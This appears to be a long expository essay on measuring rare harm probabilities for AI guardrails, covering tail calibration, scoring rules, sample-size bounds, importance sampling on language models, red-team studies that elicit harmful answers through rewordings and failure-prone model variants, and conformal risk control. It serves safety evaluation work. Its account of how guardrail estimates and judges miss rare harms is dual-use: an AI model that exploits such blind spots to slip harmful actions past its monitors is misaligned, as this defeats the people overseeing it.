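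A forecaster can pass a standard calibration test and still give the wrong probabilities for extreme outcomes. The test finds each outcome's percentile within its forecast distribution and checks that these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In a simple case of an example by Allen and colleagues, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster tosses a coin and predicts either "anywhere between −1 and 1" or "anywhere between 0 and 2". The outcome always falls in the upper half of the first range and the lower half of the second, so over many forecasts the percentiles are spread evenly. But the true chance of an outcome above 0.99 is 1%, and the forecaster gives it either 0.5% or 50.5%, which averages to about 25 times the true chance.

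Real forecasts can fail in the same way. Allen and colleagues compared methods of correcting 81,548 one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. One method assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, which gives little probability to extremes, and another used a distribution designed for extremes. Both looked well calibrated overall, and the logistic forecasts even had an average score about 1% better on a measure that adds up the Brier score over all thresholds. But the logistic forecasts predicted heavy rain far too rarely. The other method did far better, although a test of its occurrence ratio at 15 mm gave a p-value of 0.04, so it may not have been perfect either. About one day in 200 has more than 15 mm of rain, which is still 5,000 times as common as an event with a probability of one in a million.

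A more powerful model does not necessarily solve the problem. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested three kinds of model on British wind speeds, from simple formulas to generative neural networks. None was tail calibrated. Adding a penalty for tail errors during training made the forecasts of extreme winds more reliable, but worsened overall calibration and accuracy. This would often be worthwhile for a guardrail, which needs accurate estimates mainly around c, because it blocks an action whether its estimate is 10% or 40%.

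For a yes-or-no harm event there is no severity to predict, so only the occurrence ratio carries over. This is the number of harms divided by the sum of the estimates, which is 100/1 = 100 in the example of the million actions. It has to be a ratio because the difference between two small probabilities is small even when one is 100 times the other. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) subtracts the frequency of an event from its average forecast probability, which works for fairly common events but would give a difference of only about 0.0001 here. A developer would also group actions by low estimates instead of high thresholds, computing the ratio separately for estimates near 10^-6, near 10^-7 and so on. Different kinds of action would need separate ratios too, since errors in opposite directions could cancel within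 any combined group.

Severity also matters if the harm has degrees. For example, "at least $1 million of damage" covers losses of both $1 million and $1 billion. A guardrail could estimate exactly how often such events happen and still greatly underestimate their size.

### Why a good score cannot vouch for the tail

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no proper scoring rule picks up every error about extremes. Take any proper scoring rule and any true distribution, and suppose that some other distribution gives much more probability to extreme outcomes. Then, however small a margin we choose, there is a forecast with the wrong tail whose expected score is within that margin of the best possible.

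The proof mixes a small amount of the more extreme distribution into the true one. Suppose the true probability that damage exceeds x million dollars is e^-x. A forecaster gives this distribution a weight of 999,999 in a million and gives the remaining one in a million to a distribution in which the probability is 1/(1 + x)². The forecast is almost exactly right for everyday amounts. For damage above $30 million, the forecast probability is about 11,000 times too high. Shrinking the extra part brings the expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible, but the extra part will still dominate the forecast for large enough damage. If the expected penalty is finite, the argument also works when the true distribution has the rare, extreme part and the forecast lacks it. This case matters more for safety.

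Allen and colleagues show that using several scores at once does not help. However, the theorem is about the limiting shape of a distribution's tail, so it does not mean that a guardrail's estimates are impossible to score. For a single yes-or-no event, a strictly proper score has its best expected value only when the estimated probability equals the true one. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that less extreme quantities, such as the amount exceeded on one day in a thousand, are easier to evaluate. An excellent average score does not establish that the estimates of rare events are right, so somebody has to check those separately.

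### The forecaster's dilemma

If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this problem with the case of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in 2009. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public before the earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

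A simulation of 10,000 outcomes shows that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. One forecaster uses all the available information and gives the correct distribution each time. An "extremist" has the same information but always shifts the forecast upwards by a large amount. Over all the outcomes, the correct forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The ranking also reverses under the log score. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, and disappears when the available information nearly determines them.

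With a yes-or-no harm event, the problem is even starker. If only the harmful cases count, the best estimate is always p = 1, and the guardrail blocks everything. Giving harmful cases extra weight has a milder version of the same effect. If each harm counts w times as much as a harmless case, the best report is no longer q but

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w = 1,000 and q = 10^-6, this is about 10^-3. The same thing happens when a developer trains a predictor on data with a thousand times the natural share of harmful examples. The developer can correct for it by dividing the predicted odds by w, but only if they know w.

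After an accident, the system's estimate for the harmful action is also easy to misread. The guardrail blocks every action with an estimate above 10^-6, so an investigator will always find that a harmful action that got through had an estimate of at most 10^-6, even if all the system's estimates were perfect. Sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation, according to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023). The investigator should instead collect all the actions with similar estimates, harmful or not, and compare the number of harms with the number expected from those estimates.

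Lerch and colleagues describe weighted scores that emphasise extremes but remain proper, because the weight applies to the forecast's probabilities for extreme outcomes on every occasion, including those when nothing extreme happens. Under these scores the correct forecaster beats the extremist again. But weighting only changes which errors count most and adds no evidence to the data. In their simulations, statistical tests using such scores were generally no better at identifying the wrong forecast than tests using the ordinary log score.

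### Scores for small probabilities

A score for small probabilities should depend on the ratio q/p. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, needed one for estimates of events with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They chose the Itakura–Saito loss:

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

We can measure the error in an estimate as r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. This error is zero when the estimate is correct. For a hundredfold underestimate it is 100 − 4.6 − 1, or about 94, and for a hundredfold overestimate it is 0.01 + 4.6 − 1, or about 3.6. These values are the same whether the estimate is 10^-5 or 10^-9.

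The squared difference between ln p and ln q would also measure relative error, but minimizing it would give the wrong estimate. Suppose a predictor assigns equal probability to q being 10^-4 and 10^-8. The probability of harm is the average, about 5 × 10^-5, and the guardrail should block the action. The expected squared log error is smallest at 10^-6, the midpoint on the log scale, so the guardrail would let the action through. The Itakura–Saito loss is proper, so its expected value is smallest at the average.

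It has two drawbacks. It penalises underestimates more than overestimates by a fixed formula, whatever the purpose of the evaluation, and it is infinite when p = 0. Estimates of zero are common because some methods search for examples of a rare event and return zero if they find none. Wu and Hilton avoided the problem by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that anyone using such a method in practice would not have the true probabilities.

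Their alternative is the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^−α dt, from t = q to t = p.

The integral adds up a penalty between the true probability q and the estimate p. The factor (t + ε)^−α is largest near zero, so increasing α raises the penalty for errors towards zero. The small constant ε keeps both this factor and the loss at p = 0 finite. In effect, the loss compares q + ε with p + ε. With α = 2 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used for that setting, an estimate of zero for an event with q = 10^-6 has a loss of about 3 million. This figure depends heavily on ε, but they found that the ranking of the methods they compared was stable when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

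To compare events of different rarity, they multiply the loss by q^(α − 2), which makes it depend almost entirely on the ratio. Ignoring ε, the penalties for a hundredfold error are then as follows:

| α | Corresponding score | Underestimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier score | 0.49 | 4,900 |
| 1 | Log score, for small probabilities | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1.5 | None of those above | 16 | 16 |
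| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 94 | 3.6 |
| 3 | None of those above | 4,900 | 0.49 |

The two directions count equally at α = 1.5. The Brier and log scores are on the side that favours underestimates.

Scores that depend only on the ratio also have a weakness when the threshold is fixed, because they penalize an estimate of 10^-14 for a true probability of 10^-12 as much as an estimate of 10^-6 for a true probability of 10^-4. If the error affected all of the guardrail's million daily actions, the first would mean about one more harm than predicted every 2,700 years, and the second would mean 99 more a day. Parulekar and Liu also offer an optional setting that gives rarer events still more weight, which would make this problem worse for a guardrail. Relative error matters most for estimates close to c, where it determines whether a dangerous action gets through.

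Both losses also compare the estimate p with the true probability q. Wu and Hilton could approximate q because they ran small language models about four billion times each on random inputs. A guardrail's developer sees only whether harm occurred. The Itakura–Saito loss has a version for this case, ln p + Y/p, where Y is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is smallest at p = q, and any other estimate raises it by exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. But one harm at p = 10^-6 adds a million to the total, so the score depends almost entirely on a few events. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

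### Who should set the asymmetry

The choice of α can decide which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu found that their own method beat or roughly tied with its rivals at α = 1.5, but at α = 2 it did worse than a method that tended to overestimate. They suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing product safety, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. The top of that last range is hard to defend. At α = 6, a hundredfold underestimate is penalized about 40 billion times as heavily as a hundredfold overestimate, so a method could overestimate almost without limit and still score best.

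False alarms can take up a lot of staff time. Suppose 50,000 of the million daily actions have a q between 10^-8 and 10^-6, and the estimates are 100 times too high. The guardrail blocks all 50,000, although they would have caused at most 0.05 harms a day on average. If a person needed one minute to review each, the reviews would take more than 800 hours a day, which is the work of about a hundred full-time staff. An operator would then be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the guardrail off. False alarms are also hard to discover, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done.

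The threshold c already reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. If B is how bad it is to block a harmless action and H is how bad a harm is, blocking makes sense when qH > B, so c should be B/H. A threshold of 10^-6 implies that one harm is as bad as a million unnecessary blocks. If the developer also picks a predictor that exaggerates risks, this adds the same caution twice, and c no longer reflects the trade-off that the people who set it intended. It is better to aim for accurate estimates and put the caution into c. A moderately asymmetric loss is still reasonable for choosing between imperfect predictors, since an underestimate near the threshold can do far more damage than an overestimate.

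*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) treats the balance between missed events and false alarms as a policy choice, and proposes deriving it from an institution's past policies, its capacity to handle alarms and its explicit estimates of losses. This is sensible for a bank that mostly risks its own money. But every false alarm slows an AI company's products and annoys its customers, while much of the harm from a missed disaster would fall on other people. The company's past policies would reflect that imbalance. There is a good case for having a regulator or another outside body set both c and α before anyone has seen which predictor each choice would favour.

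## How much evidence a small probability needs

A score is calculated from observed outcomes, and an event with a probability of one in a million occurs in very few of them. The simplest evidence comes from running many trials and counting how many end in harm.

### Trials without a single harm

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials, each with the same harm probability q, and none of them ends in harm. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)^n. If q were large, a clean record would be very surprising, so the record is evidence against large values of q. By the usual convention, the developer rules out every q that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest q left solves

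(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. To claim with 95% confidence that q is at most 10^-6, the developer therefore needs about three million trials without a harm.

A guardrail that screens a million actions a day will screen three million in three days, but this tests the average action, and most actions are things like reading a file. The estimates that most need checking are those just under the threshold c. If 1,000 actions a day have estimates in that range, collecting three million of them will take more than eight years, and by then the agent will be doing different work. Large errors show up much sooner. If those actions really had a q of 10^-4, a record with no harm would become unlikely after 30,000 trials, or 30 days.

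The test is also hard to pass. A system with a q of exactly 10^-6 has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a harm. With a q of 10^-7, the chance is 74%, so a system's q has to be about ten times lower than the requirement before it is likely to pass.

If some trials do end in harm, the developer can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models. For x harms in n trials, the lower end L and the upper end U solve

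Σ (from k = x to n) C(n, k) L^k (1 − L)^(n−k) = α/2

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) U^k (1 − U)^(n−k) = α/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. In words, L is the value of q at which x or more harms would have a 2.5% chance, and U is the value at which x or fewer would. If there are no harms, L is 0 and U is about 3.7/n. This is a little higher than 3/n because the interval divides its 5% between the two ends. A developer who only wants an upper limit can put the whole 5% there, which gives these requirements:

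| Harms observed | Trials needed to support q ≤ 10^-6 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

Measuring q takes more data than bounding it. Ten harms in 10,000 trials give a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-3, whose upper end is almost four times its lower end. To estimate q with an error of about 10%, the developer needs around 100 harms, which would take about 100 million trials if q is 10^-6.

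The 95% describes the procedure. If many developers compute such intervals, at least 95% of the intervals will contain the true q. A developer needs a prior to say how probable it is that q lies in one particular interval.

### How a prior changes the answer

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace began by treating every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n harm-free trials, Bayes' rule gives each value a weight proportional to (1 − q)^n. The probability of harm on the next trial is the weighted average of q:

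∫ q(1 − q)^n dq / ∫ (1 − q)^n dq = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. It gives a probability of 10^-6 after 999,998 harm-free trials. That is a third of the three million above, mainly because it is an average and not a limit that q should stay below with 95% confidence. Before any trials the rule gives a probability of 1/2, which is an odd opinion to hold about reading a file.

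Now suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that harm is impossible, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all values of q. After n harm-free trials, the probability of harm on the next one is 1/(n + 2)², which falls to 10^-6 after only 998 trials. Most values of q would have produced a harm by then, so the harm-free record quickly raises the probability that harm is impossible. The thousandfold reduction in trials comes entirely from the prior, so a developer with no good reason to believe that prior is not justified in relying on the smaller number of trials.

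### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced the same problem when aircraft came to depend on software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners as fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. This requirement isn't excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

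In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to demonstrate such a rate. A system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of 10^10 hours. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000.

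Fixing each bug and extrapolating the improvement can still take too long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. But a system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. Reaching that would take 23 fixes if the trend continued perfectly, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

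Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because testing finds the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so after each fix the testers need another long clean run. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for demonstrating ultra-high reliability in complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises this difficulty, even though it highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level.

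These arguments apply only partly to a guardrail. A threshold of 10^-6 per action is hundreds of millions of times less strict than 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. Butler and Finelli also accept that testing can work for a slow system if the tests run much faster than real use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. A developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, which makes it practical to sample three million outputs. But companies update their models often, and each update raises the same doubt as a bug fix. And nobody can run three million trials of an action that might shut down a power grid.

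In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on the debate and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. How much a test can show depends on the system and the available evidence. They would now put more emphasis on how confident people should be in a claim. They also point out that good engineering practice is mainly evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults.

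Researchers including both of them have since developed a way to use such beliefs, called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the part of a prior that they can defend, such as a 50% chance that the system never fails, and then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic conclusion. With that 50% belief and n harm-free trials, the probability of harm on the next trial is at most about 0.28/n, so reaching a bound of 10^-6 takes about 280,000 trials. With a 90% belief, it takes about 39,000. The earlier figure of 998 trials relied heavily on spreading the other half of the prior evenly, which nobody had a reason to do. If the assessor states no belief at all, even a long harm-free record supports no limit, because one of the permitted priors puts all its probability on a value of q close to 1.

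A belief that a language model is perfect is hard to defend, because the model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. An assessor could instead start with high confidence that q is below some small value. But that confidence also needs evidence, and learned systems of this kind have no long engineering record.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Someone also has to decide which trials ended in harm. As computing became cheaper and long tests became feasible, Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, doubts about this part of the test grew more important. The judge may be a person or another model. Suppose it misses a fraction m of the harms and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless cases. The fraction of trials it flags is then

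q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f.

If q is 10^-6 and f is 10^-3, a million trials produce about 1,000 false flags and one real harm. The number of false flags varies by about 32 from one batch to the next, so the developer couldn't detect the real harm from the total even if they knew f exactly. It would take about four billion trials for the real harms to stand out from this variation, and the developer would have to know f to within a small fraction of one percent.

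People can fix much of this by checking every flag, which takes about 17 hours for a thousand flags at a minute each. But nobody looks at the 999,000 cases without a flag, so the misses remain. If the judge misses half of the harms at random, the developer needs six million clean trials instead of three million. If the judge always misses one type of harm, such as a well-hidden flaw in code, no number of trials will reveal that harm.

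Measuring m requires examples of real harm. If a judge catches all of 3,000 known cases, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses at most 0.1% of similar cases, but nobody has 3,000 examples of a rare and severe harm.

### Sampling where the failures are

Developers can sometimes study rare outputs with far fewer samples, because they can compute the probability that a language model gives to any particular text. Let P(x) be the probability of x in normal use, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls x harmful and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling draws x from a different distribution S, under which harm is more common, and corrects for the change:

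Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ S(x) × [P(x)/S(x)] × h(x).

The left side is the probability we want. The right side is an average over samples from S, in which each harmful sample counts P(x)/S(x) and each harmless one counts zero. Suppose one in a million outputs is harmful under P and one in ten under S, and the relative frequencies of the harmful outputs are the same under both. Each harmful sample then counts 10^-5. A thousand samples from S contain about 100 harmful ones, which gives a relative error of roughly 10%. Sampling directly from P would take about 100 million samples to get the same error.

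The average is correct in the long run as long as S can produce every harmful output that P can, but a limited sample can still mislead. Suppose two kinds of harmful output each have a probability of 5 × 10^-7, and S often produces one kind but almost never the other. Nearly every run will then give an estimate of 5 × 10^-7, half the true value, and the samples will look consistent.

### Rare words in small models

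Wu and Hilton state the problem generally. Inputs x come from a known distribution, a model M turns each into an output, and a test C returns 1 if the output has some property. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

when the probability is too small for ordinary sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a "catastrophe detector" for C, which would recognise proposed actions that cause large-scale harm.

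Their experiments were far simpler. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, that always chose the highest-scoring next token (a word or a piece of one). The event was the model choosing one particular token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they had measured using about four billion runs. They then gave each method 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would almost never have produced the target token.

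Two of the methods used importance sampling, altering inputs to make the target more likely. The one that treated each input position separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that allowed for interactions between tokens did better on the larger ones.

Importance sampling needs examples of the rare event, and these can be impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit code, but if we treat the output as random, the probability of that code is about 2^-256. Activation extrapolation is meant to estimate such probabilities from a model's internal activity without finding any examples.

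Their main version runs the model on n random inputs and records the activations from which it computes its final scores. It splits each set of activations into a part that strongly affects the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. The estimate is the fraction of these n² combinations in which the target token scores highest. With 65,536 runs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to reach probabilities near 10^-9.

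This method works if the two parts are independent. Suppose the target ranks first only when both are extreme, and each is extreme once in 1,000 inputs. Assuming independence gives a probability of 10^-6, but if the two parts always become extreme together, the true probability is 10^-3, a thousand times the estimate. The method can also overestimate, and Parulekar and Liu found that it mostly did, especially for the rarest tokens.

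In Wu and Hilton's tests, both kinds of importance sampling beat this method. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate might also reduce failures that nobody can trigger in a test. Training it to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially training it on examples of failure, which is already common practice.

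### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Parulekar and Liu measure how close the model is to choosing the target by a margin s, the target's score minus the highest score of any other token. The target comes top when s reaches zero. With intermediate levels L1, L2 and so on, up to L(K−1),

Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L1) × Pr(s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L(K−1)).

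Twenty steps with a probability of one half each give about 10^-6, and a probability of one half is easy to measure.

The method starts with a large set of activations. It discards those below the first level, replaces them with copies of the survivors, and randomly changes the copies while keeping them at or above the level. It then raises the level and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each step.

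Parulekar and Liu tested this on the same small models and the same range of probabilities, from 10^-5 down to 10^-9. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and so gave an estimate of zero. Splitting's estimates were closer on average to the true probabilities than those of the n² method, but their errors varied more from token to token.

Making the random changes also requires a rule for which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu used a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and they traced some severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal inputs, to a poor fit in its tails. The method therefore still depends on an assumption about extreme activations that ordinary data barely test. It may also generate activations that no real input would produce.

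Harmful behaviour usually takes many words or several actions, rather than a single token. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply related methods to whole texts in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They study a model that writes simple children's stories and ask, among other things, how often it writes something very hard to read.

### Harmful answers to a single request

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 full answers per request from ordinary chat models and found many failures that a single test had missed. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did equally well in the single test, but after 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%.

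With so many samples, even a very accurate judge could produce results like these by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. But for Olmo-3-7B, the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests. If false flags are equally common for every model and request, the judge's false-flag rate is at most about 2 in 100,000, which is too low to explain most of the 74%.

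Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with a version of each model that is more prone to harmful answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

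They checked it by comparing 1,000 weighted samples with 10,000 ordinary ones for each request, and most of the estimates agreed well. But they left out requests whose ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison provides little evidence about probabilities much below 10^-4. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10^-12, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

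An accurate estimate for one wording of a request may not hold for another wording of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10^-7 in the original wording and 0.19 in the worst rewording. The first figure is below the guardrail's threshold, and the second is about 200,000 times as high.

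Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use a more failure-prone version of a model. They measure how often mixtures of the two versions fail and extend the trend to the original model. On one small model, this took up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to tell requests that produced a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. A method can separate the two groups well and still give probabilities that are all ten times too low. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the trend is only an observed regularity and may not hold elsewhere.

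### From a small test to a large deployment

A company also needs to know how bad the worst request will be among the many it has not tested. Jones and colleagues estimate this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They first measure, for each test request, the probability π that it elicits the harmful behaviour. They then convert π into a score,

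ψ = −log(−log π),

which rises as π rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to find the score that only one request in n should exceed.

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies log π for the worst request by the same factor. Suppose π is 10^-8 for the worst of 100 requests and 10^-4 for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has halved, and halving it again at each step gives a forecast of 10^-2 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 10^-1 for the worst of 100,000. A harm that is very unlikely to appear in a small test can therefore become likely in a large deployment.

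They tested this method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

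For most of these tests, π was the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

All these forecasts assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to make a related forecast about the other 70%, and it was accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request must have had versions in both groups. That made the forecast easier than predicting the risk of an entirely new request.

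### What a proved lower bound can show

Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on q instead of estimating it. Their method treats all possible answers to a request as a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the probabilities of the tokens leading to it. If the text at that point is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful. The method searches for such points, without counting any answer twice, and adds up their probabilities. This sum cannot exceed q, because any harmful answers the search missed would only add to the total.

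The search follows internal signs that an answer is becoming harmful. These signs may be unreliable, but that would only weaken the bound, not make it false. This is an advantage over importance sampling, where a bad choice of S can give a wrong estimate without warning.

In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. The search generated about 1,000 tokens and proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least about 4 × 10^-7. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer, which gave a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 0.052. For a similar request to Phi-4, the proved lower bound was about 3 × 10^-14. At a billion requests a day, a failure with that probability would happen about once in 90 years.

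A lower bound above the threshold proves that the model fails the requirement, and the search supplies the harmful answers as evidence. If the bound is below the threshold, the model may or may not meet the requirement. The Llama result, for example, is compatible with a q of 4 × 10^-7 or 0.05. To prove that q is at most 10^-6, the search would have to show that answers making up 99.9999% of the total probability are harmless. Long answers can differ in so many ways that each has a tiny probability, so the search would have to check an astronomical number of them.

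Even a proven bound depends on the judge, which decides which answers count as harmful. In most of these experiments the judge was a short list of words, and an answer that named one of the listed chemicals counted as harmful. The bounds hold with certainty for how often those words appear, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the model gives somebody useful help.

### Frequencies and consequences

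Each of these studies measures how often an event occurs when the inputs come from a fixed source and a fixed judge decides what counts:

| Study | What varies | What counts as the event | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | The input | One chosen token comes top | About four billion runs |
| Angell and colleagues | The answer to a fixed request | A judge model labels the answer harmful | 10,000 answers per request |
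| Jones and colleagues | The request | Usually one harmful sentence or keyword | Up to 100,000 requests per substance |
| Nazeri and colleagues | The answer to a fixed request | Usually a word from a list | None needed for the lower bound |

The probability of harm that a guardrail estimates also depends on what happens after the model's output. Importance sampling can't simply be extended to cover this, because it needs the ratio P(x)/S(x). A developer can compute that ratio for a model's words, but nobody knows the exact probabilities of how people and institutions will respond. A simulator could supply such probabilities, but the estimate would then apply to the simulated world rather than the real one.

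These methods could still help test a guardrail. A developer could build a simulated workplace, use a more reckless version of the agent to produce many dangerous actions, and estimate how often the normal agent would propose a harmful action that the guardrail scores below 10^-6. That would expose some serious errors before anyone gets hurt. But the result would hold only for the simulated tasks, and users and people trying to misuse the agent would soon give it different ones.

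## Guarantees that assume no theory of the world

A developer who distrusts simulated tasks can use the guardrail's own record to draw conclusions about the next action. Statisticians have proved several guarantees for such inferences that hold for any predictor, however bad, and don't require a theory of how harm occurs. Some assume only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering past and future cases would not change their joint probability, as with cards from a shuffled deck. Daily temperatures from January to July aren't exchangeable, because the later ones tend to be higher. Other guarantees make the stronger assumption that cases are drawn independently from one distribution, and a few hold for any sequence of outcomes.

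### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. It turns a model's output into a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. In the most common version, the developer takes n calibration cases that the model did not train on and scores each by how badly the actual outcome fitted the model's prediction. For a new case, the set C contains every outcome whose score would be no higher than the k-th lowest calibration score. Here k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the error rate that the developer will accept. If X is the new case and Y its outcome, the coverage theorem, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues give it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), is

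P(Y ∉ C(X)) ≤ α.

The theorem follows because, when the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the k-th lowest score is at most α. The theorem holds even for a terrible model, but the sets are then larger.

With α = 10^-6 and fewer than 999,999 calibration cases, k is larger than n, so there is no k-th score and the set has to include every outcome.

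Coverage is also a weak guarantee when the only outcomes are harm and no harm. If one action in a million causes harm, a method that returns "no harm" for every action is wrong one time in a million, so it meets the coverage requirement without ever giving a warning.

### Choosing the threshold from data

Conformal risk control is more useful for a guardrail because it limits the expected loss instead of the chance of missing an outcome. Let λ be how strict the guardrail is, and let L_i(λ) be 1 if the guardrail would allow action i at that setting and the action causes harm, and 0 otherwise. The method picks the least strict λ for which

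(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. The theorem then gives

E[L_{n+1}(λ)] ≤ α

for the chosen λ. It assumes that the cases are exchangeable, that a stricter setting never increases the loss, and that the strictest setting has a loss of at most α. A guardrail can always satisfy the last condition by blocking everything.

If the developer could see all n + 1 outcomes, including the next one, they could choose the least strict setting with an average loss of at most α. Each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the next one, so the expected loss on the next case would be at most α. The real rule works because it assumes the worst about the unseen case by adding B, so it always picks a setting at least as strict as that one.

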